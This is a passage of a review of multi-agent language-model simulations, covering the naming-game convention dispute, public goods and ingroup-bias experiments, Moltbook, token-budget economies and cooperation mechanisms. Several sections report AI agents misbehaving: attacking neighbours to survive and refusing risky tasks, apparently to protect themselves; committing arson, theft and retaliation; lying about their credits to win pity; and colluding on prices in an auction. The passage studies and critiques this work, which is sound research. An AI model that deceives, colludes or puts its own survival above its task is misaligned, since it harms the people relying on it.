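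The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent must choose which letter Player 1 should pick. The prompt includes the results of the agent's last five rounds, but not the fact that the agent belongs to a group or that its partner changes. No agent receives a reward for group-wide agreement. Still, whole groups settled on a single letter with all four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama). Groups of up to 200 agents did so too. Human volunteers had also formed shared conventions in earlier versions of the game.

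The groups chose some letters more often than others. Some of this bias came from the preferences of individual agents. For example, most began with A when they could choose from the whole alphabet. But a group could also develop a bias when its members started without one. With only the letters Q and M available, new Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The share was 48.7% in the second round and 56.3% in the third.

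The bias came from how the model responded to its memories. When an agent had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, Llama 3.1 chose M next in 85% of cases. If it treated the letters alike, it would choose Q equally often when the letters were swapped, but it did so in only 45% of cases. Each agent's slight preference makes M more common, so other agents meet M more often and the preference spreads. A test of new agents would miss this bias, but giving a single agent different histories could reveal it.

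Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They started with groups that all used one letter and added agents that always used the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

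### Did the agents already know the ending?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. One is that the program has a rule that reduces an agent's stock of names to the last one that matched. This automatically makes future matches on that name more likely, so it would be trivial that agents keep choosing it.

The other objection is data leakage, meaning that the model may have learned the results of similar experiments from its training data. We couldn't tell from the agents' behavior alone whether they were forming a convention or reproducing those results, which is what the title means by "observationally equivalent".

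Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by describing it to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game, in which players benefit from making the same choice, and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted the final agreement. GPT-4.1 predicted rapid convergence on one action but did not call the setup a naming game.

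In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also point out that sticking with a successful letter can prevent a group from agreeing. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and all four agents keep their letters, the group never reaches a consensus.

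A simple count supports them. Suppose 12 of 24 agents use Q and 12 use M, and each agent repeats its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters, so the totals never change. Llama 3.1 followed this rule after its first round in more than 97% of cases. Consensus must therefore depend on how agents respond to longer and more mixed memories, which makes it less trivial than the objection suggests.

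The objection about the program also fits poorly with the published prompt, which offers every letter in each round. The model could have abandoned a successful letter, and very occasionally it did. An exact explanation of what the disputed line of code does would have strengthened the reply.

Flint Ashery and colleagues address data leakage by noting that GPT-4.1's prediction was about two players who find a common choice and keep it. The researchers also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Models that identify the game as having only two players can hardly be carrying out a remembered plan for bringing a group to agreement. Some of the more capable models added that the outcome would be different in a population, so they could produce the relevant information but did not apply it to this prompt.

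The reply also uses the committed minorities as evidence. According to the models' own answers, the best strategy after a success is to repeat it. Agents following that strategy as a fixed script would have kept the established letter, but the actual agents switched when enough partners used another one. This shows that the agents respond to their partners, but they may still rely on prior knowledge, because a model that has learned about coordination games would also adapt when its old choice stops working.

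The groups that switched unaided are harder to explain as recall. Every agent remembered only successful rounds, and an agent that tried the other letter would usually lose 50 points instead of gaining 100. Agents had no reason to leave a working convention, according to either the rewards or the usual account of coordination games. The behaviour appeared with Llama 3.1 but not with the other models, which suggests that a peculiarity of that model spread through interaction.

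Two further checks support this interpretation. Groups also developed biases when random strings replaced the letters, so familiar letters were not the only cause. Nor does the bias require the Assistant persona, since the base version of Llama 3.1 showed a strong bias by the second round.

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that data leakage is a problem in other experiments. They report that in their informal tests of the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models' answers cited existing research as the basis for their choices. They chose a coordination game partly because nothing in the literature determines which letter should win. They also concede that a prompt might or might not override a model's prior knowledge, and that this is hard to test conclusively.

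### What each side has shown

Barrie and Törnberg have shown that many models can recognise the type of game and state a sensible next move, but not that this knowledge produced the choices in the experiment. Someone who had never heard of coordination games could also work out from the rewards that repeating a match is a good strategy, so a correct answer could come from memory or reasoning. Using a completely new game, as Barrie and Törnberg propose, would address this problem.

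Agents that recognize a game could still behave like people. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached equilibrium in coordination games more often than others did. But a model trained on the economics literature is an unusual participant in a simulation of ordinary people.

Flint Ashery and colleagues have the better argument about the group results. Recalling a known outcome does not explain why groups settle on one letter more often than another, why this depends on the model, or why a group gives up a convention without outside pressure. They have not shown that learned knowledge plays no part in each agent's choices, and they accept that repeating a success is a natural inference from the prompt. Their original paper also presents the experiment as a study of AI agents, not of stand-ins for people. For that purpose, it matters less whether agents learned to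 coordinate from books about coordination, because AI agents in real use are trained on the same books.

The strongest evidence that the agents are not recalling these patterns is also evidence that they differ from people. In a comparable experiment with human groups, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention, whereas the agents' threshold ranged from one agent in 48 to two-thirds of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues regard the collective bias as apparently specific to language models and call for tests with people. The agents resemble people in agreeing on a letter, but may differ in how they choose it and how easily they abandon it.

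## How do agents behave when they are presented as AI systems?

The naming game's prompt called the agents players and gave them no biographies or jobs, but it did not present them as AI systems. An AI-framed agent is one told that it is an AI system, or that its partners are. If human-like behaviour continues under such a prompt, the human role was not needed to produce it. If it stops, results from simulated fishermen may not apply to AI systems that share a catch quota. The available studies test this only in part, because several remove the human character but keep homes, jobs, crimes or deaths in the scenario.

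### Playing another AI, or itself

*The AI in the Mirror* describes a public goods game between players presented as AI systems. The game lasts 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points per round, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to the player who contributed it. Each player earns 200 points if both always keep everything and 320 if both always contribute everything.

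GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. Half of the prompts announced a game with "one other AI agent". The other half falsely named the model itself as the opponent, so GPT-4o was told it would play GPT-4o. This let the researchers change the opponent's stated identity while keeping the real opponent the same. Each model was also told to prioritise collective welfare, told to prioritise its own payoff, or given only the rules. With three options for each model, every pair had nine combinations, and it played 100 games of each combination under both descriptions of the opponent.

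The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that no longer reminded the models in every round whom they were playing and no longer asked for reasons. For games in which both players had the same instruction, the table shows how a model's average contribution changed when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent.

| Model | Collective, first wording | Collective, reworded | Neutral, first wording | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, first wording | Selfish, reworded |
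|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

With the first wording, models with the collective instruction gave less to a supposed copy of themselves, and models with the selfish instruction gave more. After the rewording, only two of the differences were half a point or larger, and five had changed direction.

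A mistake in the prompts may explain the rise among selfish models. In the paper's appendix, the first selfish prompt that names the opponent lacks the instruction to maximise one's own payoff, although the main text includes it. If the appendix shows what the models received, these models were not told to be selfish, and their extra two to three points are not evidence of how a model treats a copy of itself. The reworded prompts contain the instruction in both conditions, and the increase shrank or reversed when they were used.

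The averages also mix a model's reaction to the name with its reaction to the other player. With the first wording, Llama contributed 2.0 to 2.6 points more when Qwen had the selfish instruction and 1.1 to 1.9 points less when Qwen had the collective one, regardless of Llama's own instruction. Llama was probably matching Qwen's contributions.

In a third experiment, each model actually played with three copies of itself, in 50 games per instruction and condition. Here the name tended to raise contributions under the collective instruction, by up to about 2.5 points for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Llama. Qwen gave more in the first five rounds, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Since cooperation fell in some games with a supposed copy and rose in some with real copies, the opponent's identity can matter, but these results don't support a general rule about whether it raises or lowers cooperation.

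All of these players were told they faced an AI, and no condition had a supposedly human partner, so the experiment cannot show what the AI framing itself changes. It also had no human players. Even without a human role, the models' contributions fell over time in most of the reworded games, as people's do. The exception was GPT-4o, which kept its contributions steady or raised them when given the collective or neutral instruction. The decline could come from the incentives or from recall, since public goods games are among the easiest for models to recognise.

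In 35 rounds, Sonnet 4's reasoning also mentioned "the human", although no human was in the game. It usually described this human as the person who had sent the rules again, and in one game it counted the repeats and referred to "the SEVENTH reminder". These rounds are a tiny share of the total, but they suggest that the model sometimes treated the game as a conversation with a user, which is the Assistant persona's usual situation.

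### Biased toward agents, even-handed with humans

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares supposedly human partners with AI ones. It adapts an experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues divided 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent distributed points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. The options ranged from favouring one recipient at the other's expense, through roughly even splits, to the reverse. Trials in which both recipients belonged to the same group served as a baseline, because the agent had no group to favour.

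When both groups consisted of agents and an agent chose payoffs for one member of each, its choices shifted toward its own group. The shift was statistically significant in all three versions of the payoffs, which differed in how much the other recipient lost. The researchers then changed only the description of the other group, telling the agents that it consisted entirely of humans, though no people took part. The shift disappeared, and the agents chose options near the middle, as in the baseline.

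The agents showed a human-like bias towards their own group even though nobody had asked them to play people. The study did not compare the size of this bias with that in human groups, and the models may have recognised the experiment, which is famous. But recognition alone does not easily explain why the bias disappeared when the recipients were human. Group membership does not easily explain it either, because the difference between agents and humans is more meaningful than an arbitrary division between agents and should have produced more favouritism.

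Wang and colleagues propose that models learn group bias from human writing, along with a separate norm against acting on that bias toward people. Post-training could produce this norm by rewarding the Assistant for treating its users well. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for simulations meant to predict how AI agents will treat one another. If an agent at the lake reads that its neighbours are Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, it may show more restraint than it would toward four other AI systems.

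### Energy, offspring and attack

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Epstein and Axtell's artificial society, in which simple individuals followed programmed rules to gather food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami replaced the rules with eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay where it is. It gains 50 units when it reaches a food source and uses 150 to produce an offspring. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or attack a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, not even survival. It gives the agents names such as Agent0, with no occupation or personality. It does not call them AI systems either, so the study tests how agents behave without a human role more than how they behave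 when presented as AI.

However, the prompts still describe the agents in terms used for living things. An agent that runs out of energy will "die", and an attacker will "attack and kill" its target. Each agent reads its age and the names of its parent and descendants, and it has to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step.

On their own, the agents found food well when they received its position as coordinates. They gathered two to three times as much energy with coordinates as with a map drawn in text characters. Masumori and Ikegami then let GPT-4o mini agents reproduce, with sharing and attacks switched off. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, which the researchers interpret as a sign of an intrinsic drive to reproduce.

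The growth could have occurred without such a drive. "Reproduce" was one of six actions that the prompt listed at every step, so an agent with enough energy that chose actions at random would reproduce within six steps on average. Most agents did reproduce soon after reaching the minimum of 150 units, though some first saved much more. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, and a similar comparison for reproduction would have helped to show whether the agents had such a drive.

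With all actions available and a limit of 60 agents, the models behaved differently from one another. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini tried to reproduce frequently and shared little. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared less when it attacked more.

In one test, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps. They ran the test with the usual prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the share of trials with an attack or a gift of energy for five of the models.

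| Model | Attack, usual prompt | Attack, "game" added | Sharing, usual prompt | Sharing, "game" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The other three models never attacked. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so even the most striking result in the table is uncertain.

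Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the model attacked less when a sentence added to the prompt called the situation a game. But that sentence also changes the kind of text the model has to continue. A prompt about two creatures starving side by side resembles the start of a survival story, and such stories often end in violence. Players in a game are expected to behave differently. On this reading, both versions of the prompt suggest a script, and the experiment measures the difference between the two scripts.

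The agents' messages also fit this reading. One wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another attacked and added, "No hard feelings." Nobody had given these agents a character, but they apologised as a person might, or as the Assistant would.

In preliminary trials, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not decisive. They did not report replacing "die" with a neutral phrase, such as a statement that the program stops calling the agent. That comparison would show more directly whether language about death produces the behaviour.

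In another test, the agents had to collect a treasure in the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o mini complied in all trials. When the path led through poison and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it "will die soon", compliance fell to 33.3% for four models, including GPT-4o, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents that refused may have been protecting themselves, or they may have expected to die before reaching the treasure, which would give even an agent that cared only about the task no reason to set out. Telling agents that they would die just after delivering the treasure would separate these motives.

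### A town of AI citizens

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a much richer society of agents that are told they are AI systems. The prompt opens with "You are an advanced AI agent in Emergence World, an agent civilization." The researchers work at Emergence AI, which sells agent systems and therefore has a commercial interest in the subject.

The rest of the prompt resembles one for a role-play simulation. Each agent has a profession, personality traits, a home and a name with a version number, such as Flora v1.01. It needs energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. It can hug, kiss and flirt, and the prompt encourages this. The prompt shares nearly all the human assumptions of Smallville's design, although it presents the characters as machines.

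The researchers ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The characters, rules and starting conditions were the same in every town. Agents began with three credits, which they needed to recharge their energy, and could win more by presenting their achievements to the others. They could also pass new laws if 70% of the agents agreed. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software let agents commit all three.

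| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Share of actions that were violent, theft or arson | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model | 15 |

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and reported similar overall outcomes, but these figures come from one run per town. They also chose inexpensive models, so the results don't show how the developers' best systems compare.

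The prompt explains much of what happened in the four single-model towns, but not the differences between them, since it was the same in all four. In the Claude town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day. Her role was to push for taxes and penalties, and her description included the view that the economy "should punish inaction". The first recorded fight in the Grok town was between Blackbox, whose description included "Take what you can", and Anchor, whose description called for "physical confrontations". These agents followed their role descriptions, much like the campaigning activist in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's environmental game.

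The prompt's wording about crime and death also suggested particular stories to the agents. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then added that physical violence is criminal. The description of arson told agents to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which gave them a motive along with the prohibition. The prompt also included a warning in capital letters that an agent would die if its energy reached zero.

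These words affected models differently. Claude agents living only with each other never committed a crime, although they read the same invitation to revenge. The GPT-5 mini agents read the same warning about death, and all of them died. They never voted, so they must have died from loss of energy rather than being voted out. If the word "die" reliably triggered a survival script, these agents should have tried harder to stay alive. Every town used the loaded words, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the crimes elsewhere.

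Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but some lied about their credits. Another model searched the logs for deception, and the researchers checked its findings against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 messages in which agents claimed to have no credits while holding some, such as "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1". This was the highest count of any town, although one false plea sent to five agents counted as five messages. People also appeal to pity, but these agents stood to gain from it because credits bought energy. The agents disagreed less than a quarrelsome town council would, casting 98% of their 332 votes in favour despite an instruction not to approve everything. The agents in Smallville were similarly agreeable.

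In the mixed town, 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions were prohibited, less than a tenth of the share in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the society around it. That is plausible, but the Grok agents also had different roles. The all-Grok figure covers all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, whose descriptions encouraged pressure and confrontation. In the mixed town, Gemini played these two, and Grok played a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a designer of new capabilities. To isolate the effect of the neighbours, the researchers would need to compare the same three Grok characters in both towns.

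Kade, a risk researcher run by Claude in both towns, committed no prohibited acts in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and the library, twice each. Kade then threatened her once and stole from her twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. This resembles human revenge, though stealing from an arsonist with plenty of credits could also be a practical response. Either way, the provocation depended on Kade having a home to lose. An AI agent without a home might still retaliate over a deleted file or a used-up budget, but *Emergence World* did not test that.

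### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a website modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. Their owners connect them to the site, so they are not characters in a researcher's experiment. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first weeks, between 27 January and 9 March 2026. The posts came from more than 120,000 agents.

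Moltbook resembles a human forum on the surface, but measures of interaction there differ greatly from those in human communities. This suggests that models trained on human conversations don't simply reproduce them. The human figures below come from earlier studies of Reddit, Twitter and other online communities.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who comment on their own post | 8.6% of threads | 30% to 40% on Reddit |
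| Pairs in which both sides respond to each other | 3.3% | 22% to 60% |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10% to 20% on Reddit |

In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. A program that classifies arguments found no connection between a comment and what it answered in 64.6% of cases, and open disagreement in 0.01%. The method may account for some of this apparent lack of interaction. The website's interface did not return all nested comments. The researchers collected 7,243 busy threads again in full, but other threads may have had more replies than were recorded. The program was also trained on human debates and may misclassify agents' comments.

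Agents that were not assigned a human life generally did not invent one in their profiles, which were closer to the Assistant than to any human character. About 62% of the profiles described an interest in AI or technology, and 18% described a helper or assistant. The profiles were a poor guide to behaviour, since 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their stated interests.

Much of what the agents did followed a set of instruction files. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it. The files also included social advice, such as "be the friend who shows up". But for most of the period, the checklist had no step for answering replies to an agent's own posts, and few agents answered them.

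Zerhoudi and colleagues found old copies of these files in an internet archive and compared activity before and after each change. When the platform limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. When a file told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotions in the main community, such posts fell by 83% but later returned. After a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, the number of posts roughly halved.

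The evidence suggests that specific instructions work better than general encouragement. The researchers conclude instead that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not, but two of these three changes were sentences in a file that an agent could have ignored. Even specific instructions did not always work. The redesigned checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which authors took part went from 13.1% to 12.7% over the four days of data.

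These before-and-after comparisons cannot rule out other causes, because thousands of agents joined and left in the same weeks. One update both introduced a verification puzzle and relaxed the rules on following other agents, so nobody can tell which change, if either, caused the later surge in posts and spam.

The larger difficulty is that the agents read more than the platform's files. An owner could also give an agent a personality, a sense of humour or a cryptocurrency to promote, and the researchers had no access to those prompts. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute features that persisted through every change to the files, such as the similar profiles and the agreeable tone, to the language models themselves. But the owners' prompts may also have stayed the same throughout, so they could explain some of these features.

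People may also have written some of the posts. Registering an account took one request to the platform's interface and then a human's confirmation, and the study did not measure how many posts came from people using an agent's account. Lively arguments on Moltbook are therefore weak evidence that AI agents argue by themselves, and dull ones may only reflect the owners' instructions. To separate the model's contribution from the owner's, researchers would need the owners' prompts and a record of which posts an agent generated without help.

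## How can a simulation avoid assuming human behaviour?

The researchers who studied Moltbook could not see what the owners had told their agents. In a laboratory simulation, the researcher writes every prompt, so they can leave out the biography, the home and the job. The agents then need another reason to act, which existing designs provide through a computing budget, the payoffs of a game, or rules that let agents make binding agreements.

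### An economy that runs on tokens

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, replaced hunger and fatigue with a cost that language models really do have. Every token an agent generates uses energy, and an agent with no energy left becomes inactive. One call to the model costs

C = k · T · S^α

Here T is the number of tokens the model generates, including those it generates while reasoning, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers set k to 0.015 and α to 0.5. A model with 4 billion parameters that generates 1,000 tokens loses 0.015 × 1,000 × √4 = 30 units. A model with 9 billion parameters loses 45 units for the same number of tokens. With α = 0, both would lose 15.

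The five agents are called agent_1 to agent_5, and each runs on a different small open model. Every round, the harness offers 12 exam questions as jobs. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents who solve the same question split the reward. Agents can also donate energy, which is the only way to reactivate an inactive agent, or do nothing. Before choosing an action, each agent recommends one to each of the others. Their memory is a log of the last ten rounds.

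A single sentence sets each agent's goal, which is to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative condition. The table shows averages over five runs of 30 rounds.

| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Energy earned per unit spent, cooperative | Donations as a share of actions, cooperative |
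|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Agents with the competitive goal never donated energy. With the cooperative goal, the smaller models gave energy to the two larger ones, which stayed active longer, but two of the donors sometimes ran out. The five agents' total number of active rounds rose only from 109 to 112, out of a possible 150.

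The donations probably did not serve the group's goal, although Hansen and colleagues describe them as self-sacrifice for the group. Qwen3.5 9B earned only 36 units for every 100 it spent, so a donation of 100 units would, on average, leave the group with 64 fewer units once the agent had spent them. The donors may have expected a larger model to earn more. They may also have followed a familiar story in which a group does not abandon one of its members, since the prompt presented staying active as survival. When the researchers set α to 0, no agent ran out of energy and all donations stopped, so the agents gave energy to revive others, not to share it more evenly.

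The energy deducted per token also had less effect than the design suggests. Dividing each agent's energy use by this rate gives an estimate of how much it wrote. In the competitive condition, Qwen3.5 9B generated about 10,000 tokens per round when each used 0.045 units of energy, and about 10,200 when each used 0.015. The other four models' output also changed by about 5% or less. Either the agents did not try to save energy, or they could not control the length of their reasoning.

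When the researchers removed all records of past rounds, the share of attempted jobs that were difficult rose from 38% to 57% with the competitive goal and from 36% to 58% with the cooperative one. Hansen and colleagues conclude that memory helps agents judge risk, but the agents did not clearly do worse without it. Qwen3.5 9B stayed active for 12.6 rounds instead of 5.2 in the competitive condition, although this figure varied widely between runs.

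Removing the recommendations had a clearer effect. Agents chose the same job as another agent 21 times per run with either goal, up from 13 with the competitive goal and 9 with the cooperative one. In another variant, agents could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone, but did so only four times across all runs. With only five runs per condition, small differences between the models mean little.

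### Strategies written in advance

An agent in the Energy Society makes a new decision every round, so its results depend on both its strategy and how well it reads a log. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) separated the two by having models write a complete strategy before the game. The model describes its strategy in English, and a second call turns the description into a Python program. The program then plays every round by itself, so a thousand rounds need no more model calls than one. The researcher can read the program before the game starts.

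GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Split or Steal, 25 for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones and cooperated with each other in almost every round. So a prompt that asks for neutrality still produces a cooperative player, perhaps because post-training favours cooperation.

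Willis and colleagues then let the attitudes compete in populations of 12 players. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another player chosen at random, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until everyone had the same attitude. When each attitude started with four players, aggression would win a third of the time by chance alone. With GPT-4o's strategies, it won 13% to 19% of runs, depending on the prompt style.

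*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* extends the method to groups of up to 256. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies, half collective and half selfish, for three games. The prompt contained no human character and described the opponents as "strategies from other AI systems". The games were a public goods game, a common-pool resource game, and a game in which everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes.

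The study also simulates 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. After several games, each user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's choice with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(peer's payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user who earned 0.3 and meets a peer who earned 0.7 copies the peer 60% of the time. If both earned the same, the user copies the peer 50% of the time. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total reward on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

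| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish assistants took over in large groups, and welfare collapsed. In the public goods game, this happened partly because members of larger groups had a stronger incentive to contribute nothing. The pot always doubled, so a contributed token returned half a token to its owner in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a token in a group of 64. Multiplying the pot by 32 in the larger group would keep the private return at one half and isolate the effect of group size.

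Imitation was not the only cause. In the common-pool game, Gemini's collective strategies worked well in groups of four, but groups of 64 made up entirely of these strategies reached only about 50% of the possible welfare. Testing a model in a small group can therefore miss a failure that appears in a large one, even if nobody instructs the model to be selfish.

This design removes human characters from the game, but its copying rule still relies on an assumption about people. Real users might stay with a familiar brand or never learn what others earn. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* therefore presents the results as a guide to risks, not a forecast. The programs also cannot change their strategy if play develops in a way they were not written to handle.

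### Changing the rules of the game

A researcher can change the rewards for cooperating instead of asking agents to be cooperative. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, an arena that compares several ways of doing this. The article appeared on the website of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. In CoopEval, six models played five games against one another and made more than 50,000 decisions.

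The researchers kept the games and models the same and changed the mechanism, meaning the rules around the game. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players see how a new partner behaved toward others. With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them. With contracts, they can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

Contracts and mediation can produce cooperation even between selfish players. In Split or Steal, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other player 3 points. Each player then earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5 − 3 = 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3 and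 defecting earns 1.

A mediator could instead cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other earns 3 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting. Neither rule requires a player to care about anyone else.

The table shows average scores for four social dilemmas, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative result. The last column shows scores after a simulated selection process in which more successful models became more common.

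| Mechanism | Score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's recent games | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, also the games of earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, nearly all models defected, and selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only one that sometimes cooperated. Contracts raised the score by more than 0.7, even though no prompt asked the models to be fair or gave them a character. A model's level of cooperation therefore depends on the mechanism, so a single game cannot measure it as a fixed trait.

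In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in these games, but the models did poorly with reputation, and more information made their results worse. Tewolde suggests that a contract states the new incentives openly, while a player has to interpret a partner's history. The scores apply to particular versions of each mechanism, so a different reputation system might do better.

Repetition also does not guarantee cooperation. The large groups in the strategy-writing study played 20 rounds, but each player saw only how many others had cooperated. A player could not respond to one defector without affecting the other 62 players.

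In a related experiment, Tewolde and colleagues told agents how similar their decisions were to their partner's. This information matters more to AI agents than to people, because two agents may be copies of the same model. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity, but whether the figure was arbitrary or came from a meaningful comparison made little difference. So the agents may have reacted more to the word "similar" than to any strategic reason for cooperating.

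### A machine role is also a role

Some researchers give agents the role of a machine instead of a person. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which each agent read, "Your function is solely as an execution algorithm." Each agent's goal was to maximise its total profit. Three buyers and three sellers, all run by language models, traded for eight rounds. They could choose to send one another private messages through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp. The prompt did not suggest that they coordinate prices.

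Many agents colluded anyway, with sellers agreeing on minimum prices and taking turns making the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was on a scale up to 10. The share of games rated at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The o3 model also took part in the auctions, so it rated its own conduct in some games. Its share was 51%.

The role may have encouraged this behaviour. According to the prompt, a separate control system handled risk checks, which were "outside the scope" of the agent's mandate. An employee with those instructions might conclude that the law was someone else's concern, and a model continuing the text could produce the same attitude. The researcher had added the description to focus the agents on profit.

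The study had no version without the machine role, so it cannot show how much the role contributed. A profit goal and a private chat channel may have been enough to lead the sellers to agree on high prices, which fit their incentives because the auction had no penalty for it.

The execution algorithm role did not make the agents' language mechanical either. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent addressed the others as "Fellow sellers" and urged them to "hold this line". Changing an agent's role from John the fisherman to an execution algorithm therefore replaces one character with another, and researchers have to test the new one in the same way.

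### When do agents form a society?

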